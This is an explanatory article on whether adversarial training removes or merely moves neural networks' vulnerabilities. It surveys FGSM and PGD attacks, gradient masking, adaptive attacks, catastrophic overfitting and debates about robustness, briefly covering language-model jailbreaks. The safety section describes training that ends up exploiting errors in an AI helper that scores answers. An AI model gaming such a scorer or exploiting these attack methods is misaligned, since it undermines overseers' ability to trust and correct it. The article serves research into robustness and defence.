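# Does adversarial training remove a network's vulnerabilities or only move them?

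## Adversarial examples, adversarial training, and what moving a vulnerability would mean

Adversarial training teaches machine-learning models to withstand inputs designed to fool them. During training, an attack algorithm searches for inputs that the model currently gets wrong, and the model then learns from those inputs paired with the correct answers. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture and return a label such as "ostrich" or "7". Adversarial training makes the attacks used in training much less effective, but researchers disagree about whether the model's other weaknesses also shrink, stay where they were, or turn up in new places.

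### Images as points, and the finding of 2013

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, stores each digit as 784 pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, so every image is a point in a 784-dimensional input space. A classifier gives each point a label, dividing the space into regions, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. Changing an image moves its point, and the label changes when the point crosses a boundary.

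Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a correctly classified photograph can lie very close to a boundary where the network's label changes, even though crossing it does not alter what the photograph shows. For an image x and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r that label while keeping all pixels in their normal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used a standard optimisation routine to approximate it. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. On AlexNet, then a leading image network, the average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the network labelled all the displayed examples as ostriches.

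Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples lie very close to ordinary images, but in directions that random noise almost never follows, which is why ordinary testing had not found them.

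Adversarial images made for one network also caused errors in another, an effect known as transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained a network on each half. They then took adversarial images made for the first network, enlarged the distortion to a standard deviation of 0.1, and tested the second network on them. It misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of equal size.

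In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues tried an early remedy. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data. Error on ordinary test images was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with a simpler form of regularisation. This result left open how the retrained network would fare in a second round of attack.

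### Why small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might form improbable "pockets", scattered through the input space as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation, which starts from a model with no hidden complexity.

A linear classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results:

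score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every coordinate whose weight is positive by ε and lower every coordinate whose weight is negative by ε. Each coordinate then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

or εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of coordinates. The limit ε on each coordinate stays the same however many coordinates there are, while the shift grows in proportion to n.

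With 1,000 weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, each coordinate shifts the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but together they shift it by 1 if they all push in the same direction. If the score was −0.5 and the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, the probability of the positive class rises from about 38% to about 62%, and the answer flips. With random signs, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is only about 0.03, which explains the contrast with noise in the 2013 experiments.

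Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after they shifted each pixel's value by 0.25 in the worst direction for the model. They argued that deep networks share this weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. An attack that treats the network as linear also fooled deep networks. A maxout network, which has piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

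This account is exact for linear models but only an approximation, possibly a rough one, for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial counterpart usually lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The attack still works, so small changes can accumulate even when a network isn't strictly linear. Rival accounts trace adversarial examples to useful but fragile patterns in the data or to crowded internal representations, and lead to different predictions about whether training can remove them.

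### Threat models and the shape of the ball

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may do anything, since such an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could refute the claim. Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who has the network's weights and knows how the defence works.

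On capabilities, most work limits the attacker to a perturbation ball, meaning all inputs within a distance ε of the original. The shape of the ball depends on how one measures distance, and three measures, called norms, recur throughout the literature. In two dimensions the L∞ ball is a square, the L2 ball a circle and the L1 ball a diamond. Their differences matter more as dimensions are added, as two changes to an input with 1,000 coordinates show:

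| Norm | What it measures | Every coordinate moves by 0.01 | One coordinate moves by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest single move | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| L1 | the sum of all moves | 10 | 0.3 |

The two changes are about equally large in L2, but the second is thirty times as large as the first in L∞ and far smaller in L1. Training on the L∞ ball of radius 0.01 includes changes of the first kind but none of the second. An attack can therefore be small by one measure and still fall outside the region that training covered. For the same reason, attack success rates do not carry over from one threat model to another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes this point about attacks on such systems.

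The ball stands in for human judgement. An adversarial example is an input that a person would label the same way as the original, and, as the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out, no program can check that condition. Researchers instead pick a ball small enough that the true label should not change inside it, and treat every point in it as having the label of its centre. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that such balls match real attackers poorly, but defend them as a well-defined first test. A model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, though passing does not guarantee that it will withstand them.

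### From one step to many

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's answer is. A training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjust the pixels to raise the loss.

The one-step version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

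x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For a linear model, this is the best possible attack in the L∞ ball. For a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so a single long step can miss errors that several short steps would find. Networks trained only on one-step attacks can fail badly against stronger attacks.

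Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the short steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for both training and testing. In the L∞ ball it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
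4. If a pixel has left the ball, set it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255 and seven attack steps of size 2. A pixel with the value 100 may then range from 92 to 108. If the attack starts the pixel at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel goes to 107, then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. Other norms use the same loop with different rules for the step and the projection.

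Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under a stated attack, so the figure depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was right on 87.3% of unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The network and the ball of allowed perturbations were the same for both attacks, so the lower figure under PGD reflects a better search for errors. Any such figure is an upper bound on true robustness, because a still better search might find errors that this one missed. A lower bound requires a proof that no input in the ball changes the model's answer, which is called certified robustness.

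### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the data small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each image with the largest loss anywhere in its ball:

minimise over θ: E [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of permitted changes, x + δ is the altered image, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the defender solves the outer minimisation. In practice, the algorithm runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images. It repeats this with each new batch, so the examples change as the weights do.

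Adversarial training is harder than ordinary training because it has to keep the whole square around each point on the right side of the boundary. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through these squares. The boundary then has to bend, and a network needs more capacity to represent it.

If the inner maximum for an image were known to be small, no permitted change could fool the network on that image. PGD only estimates the maximum, so the guarantee depends on how well it searches. The objective also contains no term for points outside the balls. Lowering the objective may improve, worsen or not change the network's answers there, and the formula gives no reason to expect one outcome over another. Whether vulnerabilities move depends mostly on what happens at these points.

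### Removed, moved, left in place

If a new kind of attack beats an adversarially trained network, the network is still vulnerable, but training may not have caused the vulnerability. A vulnerability is *removed* if the error is gone, *moved* if training has produced a new error elsewhere, and *left in place* if the error elsewhere is an old one that training did not affect. The trained network fails in the same way in the last two cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about the network before adversarial training.

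The test is to run the same new attack on the network before and after adversarial training. Suppose the original network classifies 40 of 100 attacked images correctly. If the adversarially trained network classifies 70 correctly, training removed errors of a kind it did not target. If it classifies about 40 correctly, training left those errors in place. If it classifies only 20 correctly, training moved errors, making the network more vulnerable to this attack.

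Goodfellow and colleagues made an early comparison of this sort, testing with the same attack they used in training. Their maxout network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples without adversarial training, and a network of the same kind misclassified 17.9% with it. The trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made against the original, while the original misclassified 40.9% of those made against the trained network. Much of the vulnerability to this attack had therefore gone, and the trained network's own adversarial examples fooled the original more often than they did the trained one. Some of the remaining 17.9% could still be new errors, since the rates do not show whether both networks failed on the same images.

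Comparing only the total number of images each network classifies correctly can hide changes in which images it gets wrong. Two networks can each be right on 40 images with none in common, in which case adversarial training has fixed some errors and created as many others. Comparing the results image by image reveals this. The attack must also be rerun against each network, because examples made for the original network can make the new one look more robust than it is. If a new attack already fools the original network on every image, the totals cannot show whether adversarial training made the network more vulnerable to that attack. One can then compare how much an image must be changed before each network errs, a measure that Carlini and colleagues list alongside worst-case loss.

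The harder problem is that an attack may fail because its search went wrong. Some defences distort the gradients that attacks follow, so PGD misses errors that are still in the same place. This is called gradient masking, and in a before-and-after test it looks like removal. The safeguard is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states in its rules for grading evidence that a fixed attack on a fixed defence cannot support a claim about an attacker who adapts.

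In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against attacks that their designers considered adaptive. The new attacks got past all thirteen, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model. Most of the thirteen did not rely on adversarial training, so the result doesn't tell us whether that method works, but it does show how easily a defence can seem to have removed errors that are still there.

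## The positions: moved, removed, or unanswerable without a stated attack

New attacks have beaten one defence after another, and researchers disagree about what this means for adversarial training. Some expect errors to survive it, or new ones to appear, however long the training continues. Others expect it to remove the errors if the network is large enough and has enough data. Some security researchers object that neither position can be right or wrong until someone states what the attacker is allowed to do.

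### Whack-a-mole and the lump under the carpet

Pessimists sometimes compare a network's vulnerabilities to a lump under a carpet, which goes down where someone presses on it and comes up somewhere else. The comparison implies that adversarial training reduces the errors it targets, which few people dispute. It also implies that every error training removes reappears elsewhere, so the total stays the same. Most arguments for the pessimistic view support something weaker than this second claim.

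In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot compared the working defences of the time to a game of whack-a-mole, because they "close some vulnerabilities, but leave others open". Their main example was adversarial training with a cheap one-step attack such as FGSM. The trained network usually resisted new examples from the same attack, but a multi-step attack usually fooled it. Examples made for a different network often fooled it too, even where a direct attack failed. They concluded that the training did more to flatten the network's gradients than to correct its answers. Their argument implies that training left errors in place, but not that it created them.

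Training with PGD addresses the complaint about one-step attacks, but Goodfellow and Papernot were also pessimistic for more general reasons. A classifier has to give a good answer on every possible input, but it performs well on only a tiny share of them. The attacker's search for errors is also a complicated optimisation problem, and no good theory describes its solutions, so a defender can hardly prove that a defence rules out a whole set of adversarial examples.

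One conjecture in AI safety is that adversarial training does move vulnerabilities. A network with random weights already has many adversarial examples, and ordinary training adds new ones. Adversarial training continues the same process, so it may remove some adversarial examples while adding others in unrelated directions that the attack used in training doesn't search. The main evidence is that robustness to one kind of attack often brings little robustness to another, but this would also happen if training had left the other errors unchanged.

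Counting a network's adversarial examples before and after adversarial training would show whether the training removes vulnerabilities or only moves them. If the total fell, the conjecture that training only moves them would be wrong, and training against a wide enough range of attacks and a strong enough attacker might eventually produce a network that nobody could exploit.

Such a count is hard to define. Imagine the input space as a white sheet with the misclassified inputs in red. An ordinary test is like throwing darts at the sheet and recording how often they hit red. A test of adversarial vulnerability is like measuring the distance from a dart that landed on white to the nearest red. Tiny scattered dots can leave every point on the sheet close to red, yet cover no more area than one large blot. Adversarial training could therefore move the red away from ordinary images while increasing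 its total area, or reduce the area while leaving the remaining red close by. The picture has only two dimensions and may mislead about spaces with thousands, but it shows why "less vulnerable" needs a stated measure.

### Squiggles, and whether capacity removes them

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed about how robust machine learning can be made. Zack M. Davis quotes their exchange in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* and explains why it matters for AI safety. Developers might use a learned function to judge whether an action is good, then let an AI system search for actions that score well. The function could be right on almost every ordinary case and still be unsafe, because a very large search will reach strange cases where it may behave quite differently.

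Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step, to leave "squiggles" in whatever it learns. These are inputs from outside the training data that look typical of that data, but the network gives them a label nobody intended. He did not think a better optimiser would solve the problem, because any optimiser powerful enough to recover the intended boundary in detail from human labels would be too powerful for anyone to assume it was a neutral tool.

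He predicted that by the time anyone is trying to build human-level AI with machine learning, no competitive form of supervised learning by gradient descent will be free of squiggles that a powerful intelligence can find. He also predicted that no amount of computing power the universe could supply would remove them by itself. He still favoured the research, and said he would recommend giving Ian Goodfellow $1 billion for it if Goodfellow could use the money productively.

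The prediction is hard to refute as worded. A network that withstands PGD, or even every known attack, might still have errors that a more capable attacker would find. The word "competitive" makes refutation harder still, because a method that gained robustness but lost a lot of ordinary accuracy would not count against him.

Christiano guessed in reply that the smallest network that classifies every perturbed image correctly is bigger, and needs more data, than the smallest one that classifies most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a big enough network and enough data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. He added that if the inputs change after training, one can retrain on the new ones and repeat until the process converges. He thought the problem was harder when even a tiny number of failures would be catastrophic.

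Both predictions could come true. Christiano's is about perturbations of natural images, a set that researchers can define and train on, while Yudkowsky's is about anything a powerful intelligence could find. A network could correctly label every photograph under every permitted change and still mislabel inputs that nobody thought to include in that set.

Davis sided tentatively with Christiano when he published *Ironing Out the Squiggles* in April 2024. He begins with the fact that different networks often share adversarial examples, down to the wrong label. If these examples were accidents of a crude optimiser, they should differ between networks, just as bugs should differ between hastily written programs. The overlap fits the view that networks pick up patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. On this view, gradient descent has done what the data rewarded, so changing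 what the data rewards could change what the network learns. But *Discussion and Author Responses* makes clear that fixing a model's bugs would not be enough if useful patterns also cause adversarial examples.

Davis holds that a robust classifier should change its answer only when a person would too. He was swayed by an experiment in which images altered to fool adversarially trained networks also changed people's judgements. He called this a clue, said he was judging as a non-expert, and acknowledged that it might be too early to decide.

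A reader who commented on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* had the opposite impression, that adversarial training only patches symptoms. On this view, it may teach a network to rely less on certain patterns, such as pixel-level detail, without correcting whatever led the network to rely on them. Another reader replied that large models already depend less on fine detail. The commenter answered that developers had been deliberately trying to correct that dependence, so scale itself might not be the cause.

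The comment also contains an objection that would apply even if adversarial training worked well for images. Adversarial training requires a list of permitted attacks and a correct label for every attacked input. If the attacker is a superintelligent system trying to optimise the world, nobody can write the list. Researchers assume that a slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat, but they cannot assume that a slightly altered situation is as good as the original. People could label the situations one by one, but that is slow and expensive, and human judgement may also have adversarial examples.

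### Who moves first

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, described attack and defence as a game whose outcome depends heavily on who moves first. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. His example was the text CAPTCHA, in which a website distorts letters so that only people should be able to read them. The distortion is the attack, and machine-learning systems that train on it have been able to read such letters since 2013. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished network and choose whatever works against it. Goodfellow called this version extremely difficult and the main reason the problem remained unsolved.

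Each side of the dispute has a stronger case in one of these games. Adversarial training can remove errors that a known attack exposes. This does not establish whether it helps against an attacker who has not yet chosen a method, and most of the pessimistic arguments are about that attacker.

Goodfellow also regarded the perturbation ball as a toy problem. He wanted the ball to be as large as possible without changing the true label, so that it tests more of the input space, but real attackers have no reason to stay inside it. They can tamper with a physical stop sign or place an ordinary object in an odd setting. When Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, a state-of-the-art vision model gave the photo a single tag, "material".

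He had hoped that a simple method would win the toy game and also do well on points outside the ball. By 2018 the best results came from training directly on the measure used in the test, and those defences did not carry over to other inputs. Certified defences had the same limit, because each proof covered only one ball. He thought that methods that do not train against a specific attack had a better chance of generalising.

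Even the choice between two networks depends on the attacker. On ImageNet, a large photo dataset, Goodfellow compared an undefended network with a defended one that was more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. The defended network was the better choice only if at least about 7.1% of inputs were adversarial, and a smarter attack could change that figure. He added that two networks with the same volume of errors may not be equally safe. He preferred the one whose mistakes are harder to find or worth less to the attacker, so by his standard moving a vulnerability can be an improvement.

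Robustness tests usually pick the images at random and let the attacker choose only the change to each one. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, considered an attacker who can choose the image as well. This attacker submits ordinary test images until the network gets one wrong, then submits the same image again and again. If the network errs on a share r of ordinary images, finding a mistake takes 1/r attempts on average. With m attempts in total, the error rate under attack is

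(m − 1/r) / m

A CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate makes its first mistake after about 50 images. An attacker with 10,000 attempts can then keep resubmitting the misclassified image, causing errors on about 99.5% of the attempts. If the classifier's error rate were 0.2%, the attacker would still succeed on 95% of attempts. Reducing that to 5% would require a classifier that misclassifies only about one image in 10,000. Adversarial training doesn't help against this attack, because it generally does not reduce errors on unaltered images and often adds a few.

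Randomizing a model's answers offers only limited protection if the probabilities at each input stay fixed. An attacker needs only one input for which a wrong label is the most likely answer, and submitting it repeatedly will cause an error more than half the time. Goodfellow suggested models that keep changing after deployment as a research direction, but reported no results.

How much the repeated mistake matters depends on how freely the attacker can retry. A low average error rate deters someone who wears patterned glasses to fool the face recognition at a guarded entrance, because each attempt risks arrest. But someone trying to get a fake political image past a detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and needs only one to pass, so removing most of the errors only makes the search longer.

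### A decade of work on the toy problem

Progress has been slow even inside the ball. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini presented his field to AI alignment researchers as a cautionary tale. He said it had produced over 9,000 papers in ten years but made very limited progress on a task that any five-year-old can do, such as telling a cat from guacamole after an attacker has slightly changed the pixels. His plot of the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows a roughly steady rise until 2020. Accuracy would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk if that rate had continued, but it levelled off over the next four years. He suggested that the problem may have been too hard, since it gives the attacker full access to the model and control over every pixel.

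Carlini also demonstrated how unreliable the checks can be, using a defence presented that year at a leading computer security conference. The network classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. When he ran the attack that came with the defence, accuracy on the test images rose to 100%, although an attack is supposed to lower it. He reversed the attack's direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%. As with the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined, the original evaluation had missed errors that already existed.

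*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Carlini co-wrote, describes even robustness to small, bounded perturbations as largely unsolved. That is compatible with partial removal, because training can remove many of a network's errors and the network can still fail far too often for anyone to call the problem solved.

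Their larger worry is that researchers have moved on to problems that are harder to state. Much recent work concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce text its developers have trained it to refuse. For an image classifier, the right answer depends on the input, so researchers had to limit the attacker to the ball. Jailbreaks have no comparable limit, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt. Success is also vaguely defined. If a prompt contains harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the model may produce harmful text without revealing a new weakness.

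Rando and colleagues discuss several replies: the change of subject may simply mean that researchers are at last tackling real security problems, stopping certain outputs in every context may be simpler than classifying every image correctly, and newer models seem harder to attack. They answer that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, and that better average behaviour has brought little improvement in the worst case. For scientific work, they recommend narrow, formally defined problems, on which researchers can at least measure progress.

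### What follows if robustness never comes

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes the consequences for AI safety. Many plans for controlling a powerful AI system use other AI systems as helpers, for example to score its answers during training. Training then rewards the main system for any answer the helper scores highly, even by mistake. The training process becomes a search for the helper's errors, even if nobody intends an attack. People can correct the helper if they notice its errors in time and are not fooled by the same answers.

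In 2023 the essay gave subjective probabilities of 20% that adversarial robustness would be solved before AI transforms the economy, 45% that it would be solved afterwards, and 35% that it would never be solved. "Solved" here means only that attackers cannot in practice cause a catastrophe. They may still get a somewhat better deal from an AI system in a trade.

The argument for "never" is that advances in machine learning help attackers as well as defenders. The AI systems of 2040 would probably withstand the attacks of 2020 but could still fall to attacks developed in between. General competence may not protect a system. People are intelligent and still fall for extreme manipulation, and researchers have beaten Go programs that play far better than any human. Even a well-intentioned AI system would then be dangerous, because an enemy could trick it. States might deter such attacks by threatening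 to retaliate, but they often can't easily tell who carried out a digital attack.

Cryptography offers a hopeful precedent. Codebreakers kept up with cipher designers for many decades. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, but its successor, introduced in 2001, has withstood close study ever since. So a long run of broken defences doesn't prove that every later one will break. The FAR.AI writers nevertheless preferred to work on safety methods that tolerate vulnerable components, partly because so many researchers had already worked on robustness with only modest gains.

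### Where the views part

Within the perturbation ball used in training, everyone expects adversarial training to make the attack it uses less effective. They disagree about how much of the gain is gradient masking and would disappear under a better search for adversarial examples. If Christiano's guess is right, the remaining errors should shrink as networks and datasets grow. The plateau Carlini described is evidence against this, unless the networks were still too small.

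Running the same attack outside the ball before and after training can distinguish the conjecture that errors move from the whack-a-mole argument, according to which errors there only stay where they were. If a network became more robust to attacks it had never trained on, that would be evidence against both, at least for those attacks.

A defender can add each new attack to the training and repeat the process. Christiano expected this kind of retraining to converge, while on the carpet view each round leaves new vulnerabilities to attack. Go is a good test because its rules determine who has won, so nobody has to judge whether an altered input still means the same thing.

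Language models have no equivalent of the ball, so it is unclear what "all perturbations" would cover. Carlini thought they might still be easier to defend, because a prompt can be changed in far fewer ways than an image with a million continuous values. He worried more that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had worked.

These disagreements come from different ideas about what causes the vulnerabilities. If the cause is flaws peculiar to one network, it might be possible to repair them. If the network relies on fragile patterns that help it predict the label, training has to give it something else to rely on, which may make it less accurate. If its internal representations are crowded, a larger network might help by giving them more room.

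Comparing the network's internals before and after adversarial training can help decide between Davis and his critic. If training only patches symptoms, the network should keep using mostly the same patterns but rely less on those most exposed to attack. For Davis to be right, the network must shift more broadly towards the patterns that people use.

A proof that any classifier must have errors close to most of its inputs would mean that extra capacity could not help. The "no free lunch" theorem does not prove this. Under that theorem, no learning algorithm beats another on new data when results are averaged over all possible datasets, which might suggest that all are equally vulnerable. But Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out that the theorem assumes nothing about the structure of the problem, whereas work on adversarial examples assumes that a small change to an input doesn't change the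 correct label.

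## Inside the region trained on: how much vulnerability is removed

Adversarial training should work best inside the perturbation ball, where training and testing cover the same inputs. Early results were poor even there, though published scores often made them look better.

### One-step training on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a leading image classifier of the time, on ImageNet. Half of each batch was adversarial images, made with a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the label with the lowest predicted probability instead of away from the correct label. They then tested the network with the same attack and with two attacks that take many small steps. The table shows accuracy when each pixel may change by up to 4 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

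| Attack | ε | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, towards the least likely label | 4 | 27.2% | 74.0% |
| One step, towards the least likely label | 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely label | 4 | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely label | 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Many steps, away from the correct label | 4 | 28.1% | 25.2% |
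| Many steps, away from the correct label | 16 | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The adversarially trained network did almost as well against the one-step attack as on unaltered images, where it was right 77.6% of the time. It gained very little against the multi-step attack towards the least likely label. It did slightly worse than the ordinary network against the multi-step attack away from the correct label, at every size tested. A few of those errors may be new, although a three-point gap could also be chance variation between training runs. Most of the errors under the multi-step attacks were there before adversarial training.

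The network could also adapt to details of the attack. When Kurakin and his co-authors kept ε fixed during training, the network became robust only to changes of that exact size, so they drew ε at random for each image. Networks trained on plain FGSM classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, so the change contains some information about the label, and the network had learned to use it. This "label leaking" disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label or took many steps.

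### How a network can defeat an attack and keep its errors

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* why one-step training fails. The training lowers the loss on whatever examples the attack produces. A network can achieve this equally well by answering correctly throughout the ball or by bending the loss surface near each image so that the attack goes in a useless direction.

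Suppose an attacker may change a single pixel by up to 8 in either direction, and the network misclassifies the image when the change is above +5. Training could create a small dip in the loss surface around the original image, so that the gradient there points towards lower pixel values. FGSM then jumps to −8, where the network is right, and the attack fails. An attack that starts at +3, outside the dip, follows the gradient to higher pixel values and finds the error.

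Tramèr and his co-authors found this kind of distortion in the network that Kurakin's team had trained. On an ordinary Inception v3, a one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. On the adversarially trained network, it reached 7%. The two attacks also changed the image in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02, down from 0.13. The average size of the gradients rose from 0.10 to 0.17, although Goodfellow and Papernot had suggested that the gradients become flat. The loss surface near each image was therefore steep, but its slope was a poor guide to where the loss was highest.

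Transferred attacks confirmed that errors remained. The team made one-step examples against an undefended network, Inception v4, and tried them on other networks. The error rates were:

| Target | Examples made against the target itself | Examples transferred from Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 26.6% | 36.3% |

An attacker with full access to the adversarially trained network fooled it less often than one who had never seen it. This makes sense only if the network's gradients pointed the attacker's search in the wrong direction, an effect called gradient masking. The transferred examples were the same for the networks with and without adversarial training, so the target's gradients could not affect them. On those examples, adversarial training cut the error rate by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 43 points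 under the direct attack, so most of the apparent improvement came from gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed also training a network on adversarial examples made against other, fixed networks. The network being trained cannot weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients. One network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 defence competition, in which attackers had no access to its weights.

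### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training with FGSM remained attractive because it needs only one gradient computation to produce each training example, while seven-step PGD needs seven. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that FGSM training can produce real robustness if each attack starts from a random point in the ball. But they also saw training runs in which accuracy under PGD collapsed to almost zero within a single pass through the training data, while accuracy under the one-step attack stayed high. They called this catastrophic overfitting.

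Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that the collapse still occurs with a random start, but only for larger balls. During the collapse, the network becomes strongly non-linear inside the ball, so the gradient at one point no longer predicts the gradient at another. They prevented the collapse by adding a penalty for misalignment between gradients in the same ball.

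*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows that the failure sets in abruptly as the ball grows. The tests used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. With plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 74.7% at ε = 2, 61.6% at ε = 4 and 0.00% at ε = 8. The network trained at ε = 8 still classified 84.9% of unaltered images correctly, more than any of the three improved one-step methods in the comparison. Training with a random start kept 35.8% robust accuracy at ε = 8 and fell to zero at ε = 10. Someone who checked only accuracy on unaltered images or against the training attack could therefore miss a complete loss of robustness.

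When one-step training does not collapse, it comes close to PGD. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a one-step method with added noise reached 22.7% on CIFAR-100 (a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), while ten-step PGD reached 23.8%. At ε = 32, the one-step method fell to zero and PGD kept 4.1%. One-step training therefore does not always cause masking, but a weak training attack makes it possible.

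### Why training with PGD held up

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and they defeated six of these completely and one partly. When computing the attack, they replaced steps that had no usable gradient with smooth approximations, and averaged the gradient over many random draws if a defence was random. Mądry and colleagues' PGD training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

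A likely reason is that PGD's random start and repeated steps make gradient masking much less effective against it than against FGSM. A dip in the loss around the original image doesn't hide an error elsewhere in the ball from PGD. To lower the training loss by masking alone, a network would need misleading gradients along most of the paths the search might take. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from many random points and found that it reached similar losses each time, which suggests that it wasn't overlooking points with much higher loss.

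Later attacks found few errors that PGD had missed in the CIFAR-10 network from "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks". Its accuracy was 45.8% under 20-step PGD in the original paper and 44.04% under AutoAttack in an early edition of RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. Four other defences in the same table, published in 2019 and 2020, had accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%, about the same as an undefended network.

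One way to detect masking is to let an attack change every pixel to any value. Such an attack can replace the image entirely, so accuracy should drop to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marks on voting ballots, reports that one network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with this much freedom. This was because the attack failed to find changes that would fool the network, not because the network was robust.

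An attack that uses gradients should also do at least as well as a comparable attack without them. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing tool that compares the two and flags large discrepancies. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found masking in two published defences because attacks without gradients were more successful against them. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One performed well against attacks that used its gradients but failed against attacks that did not. Another, which rebuilt images more realistically, lost little accuracy even under adaptive attacks.

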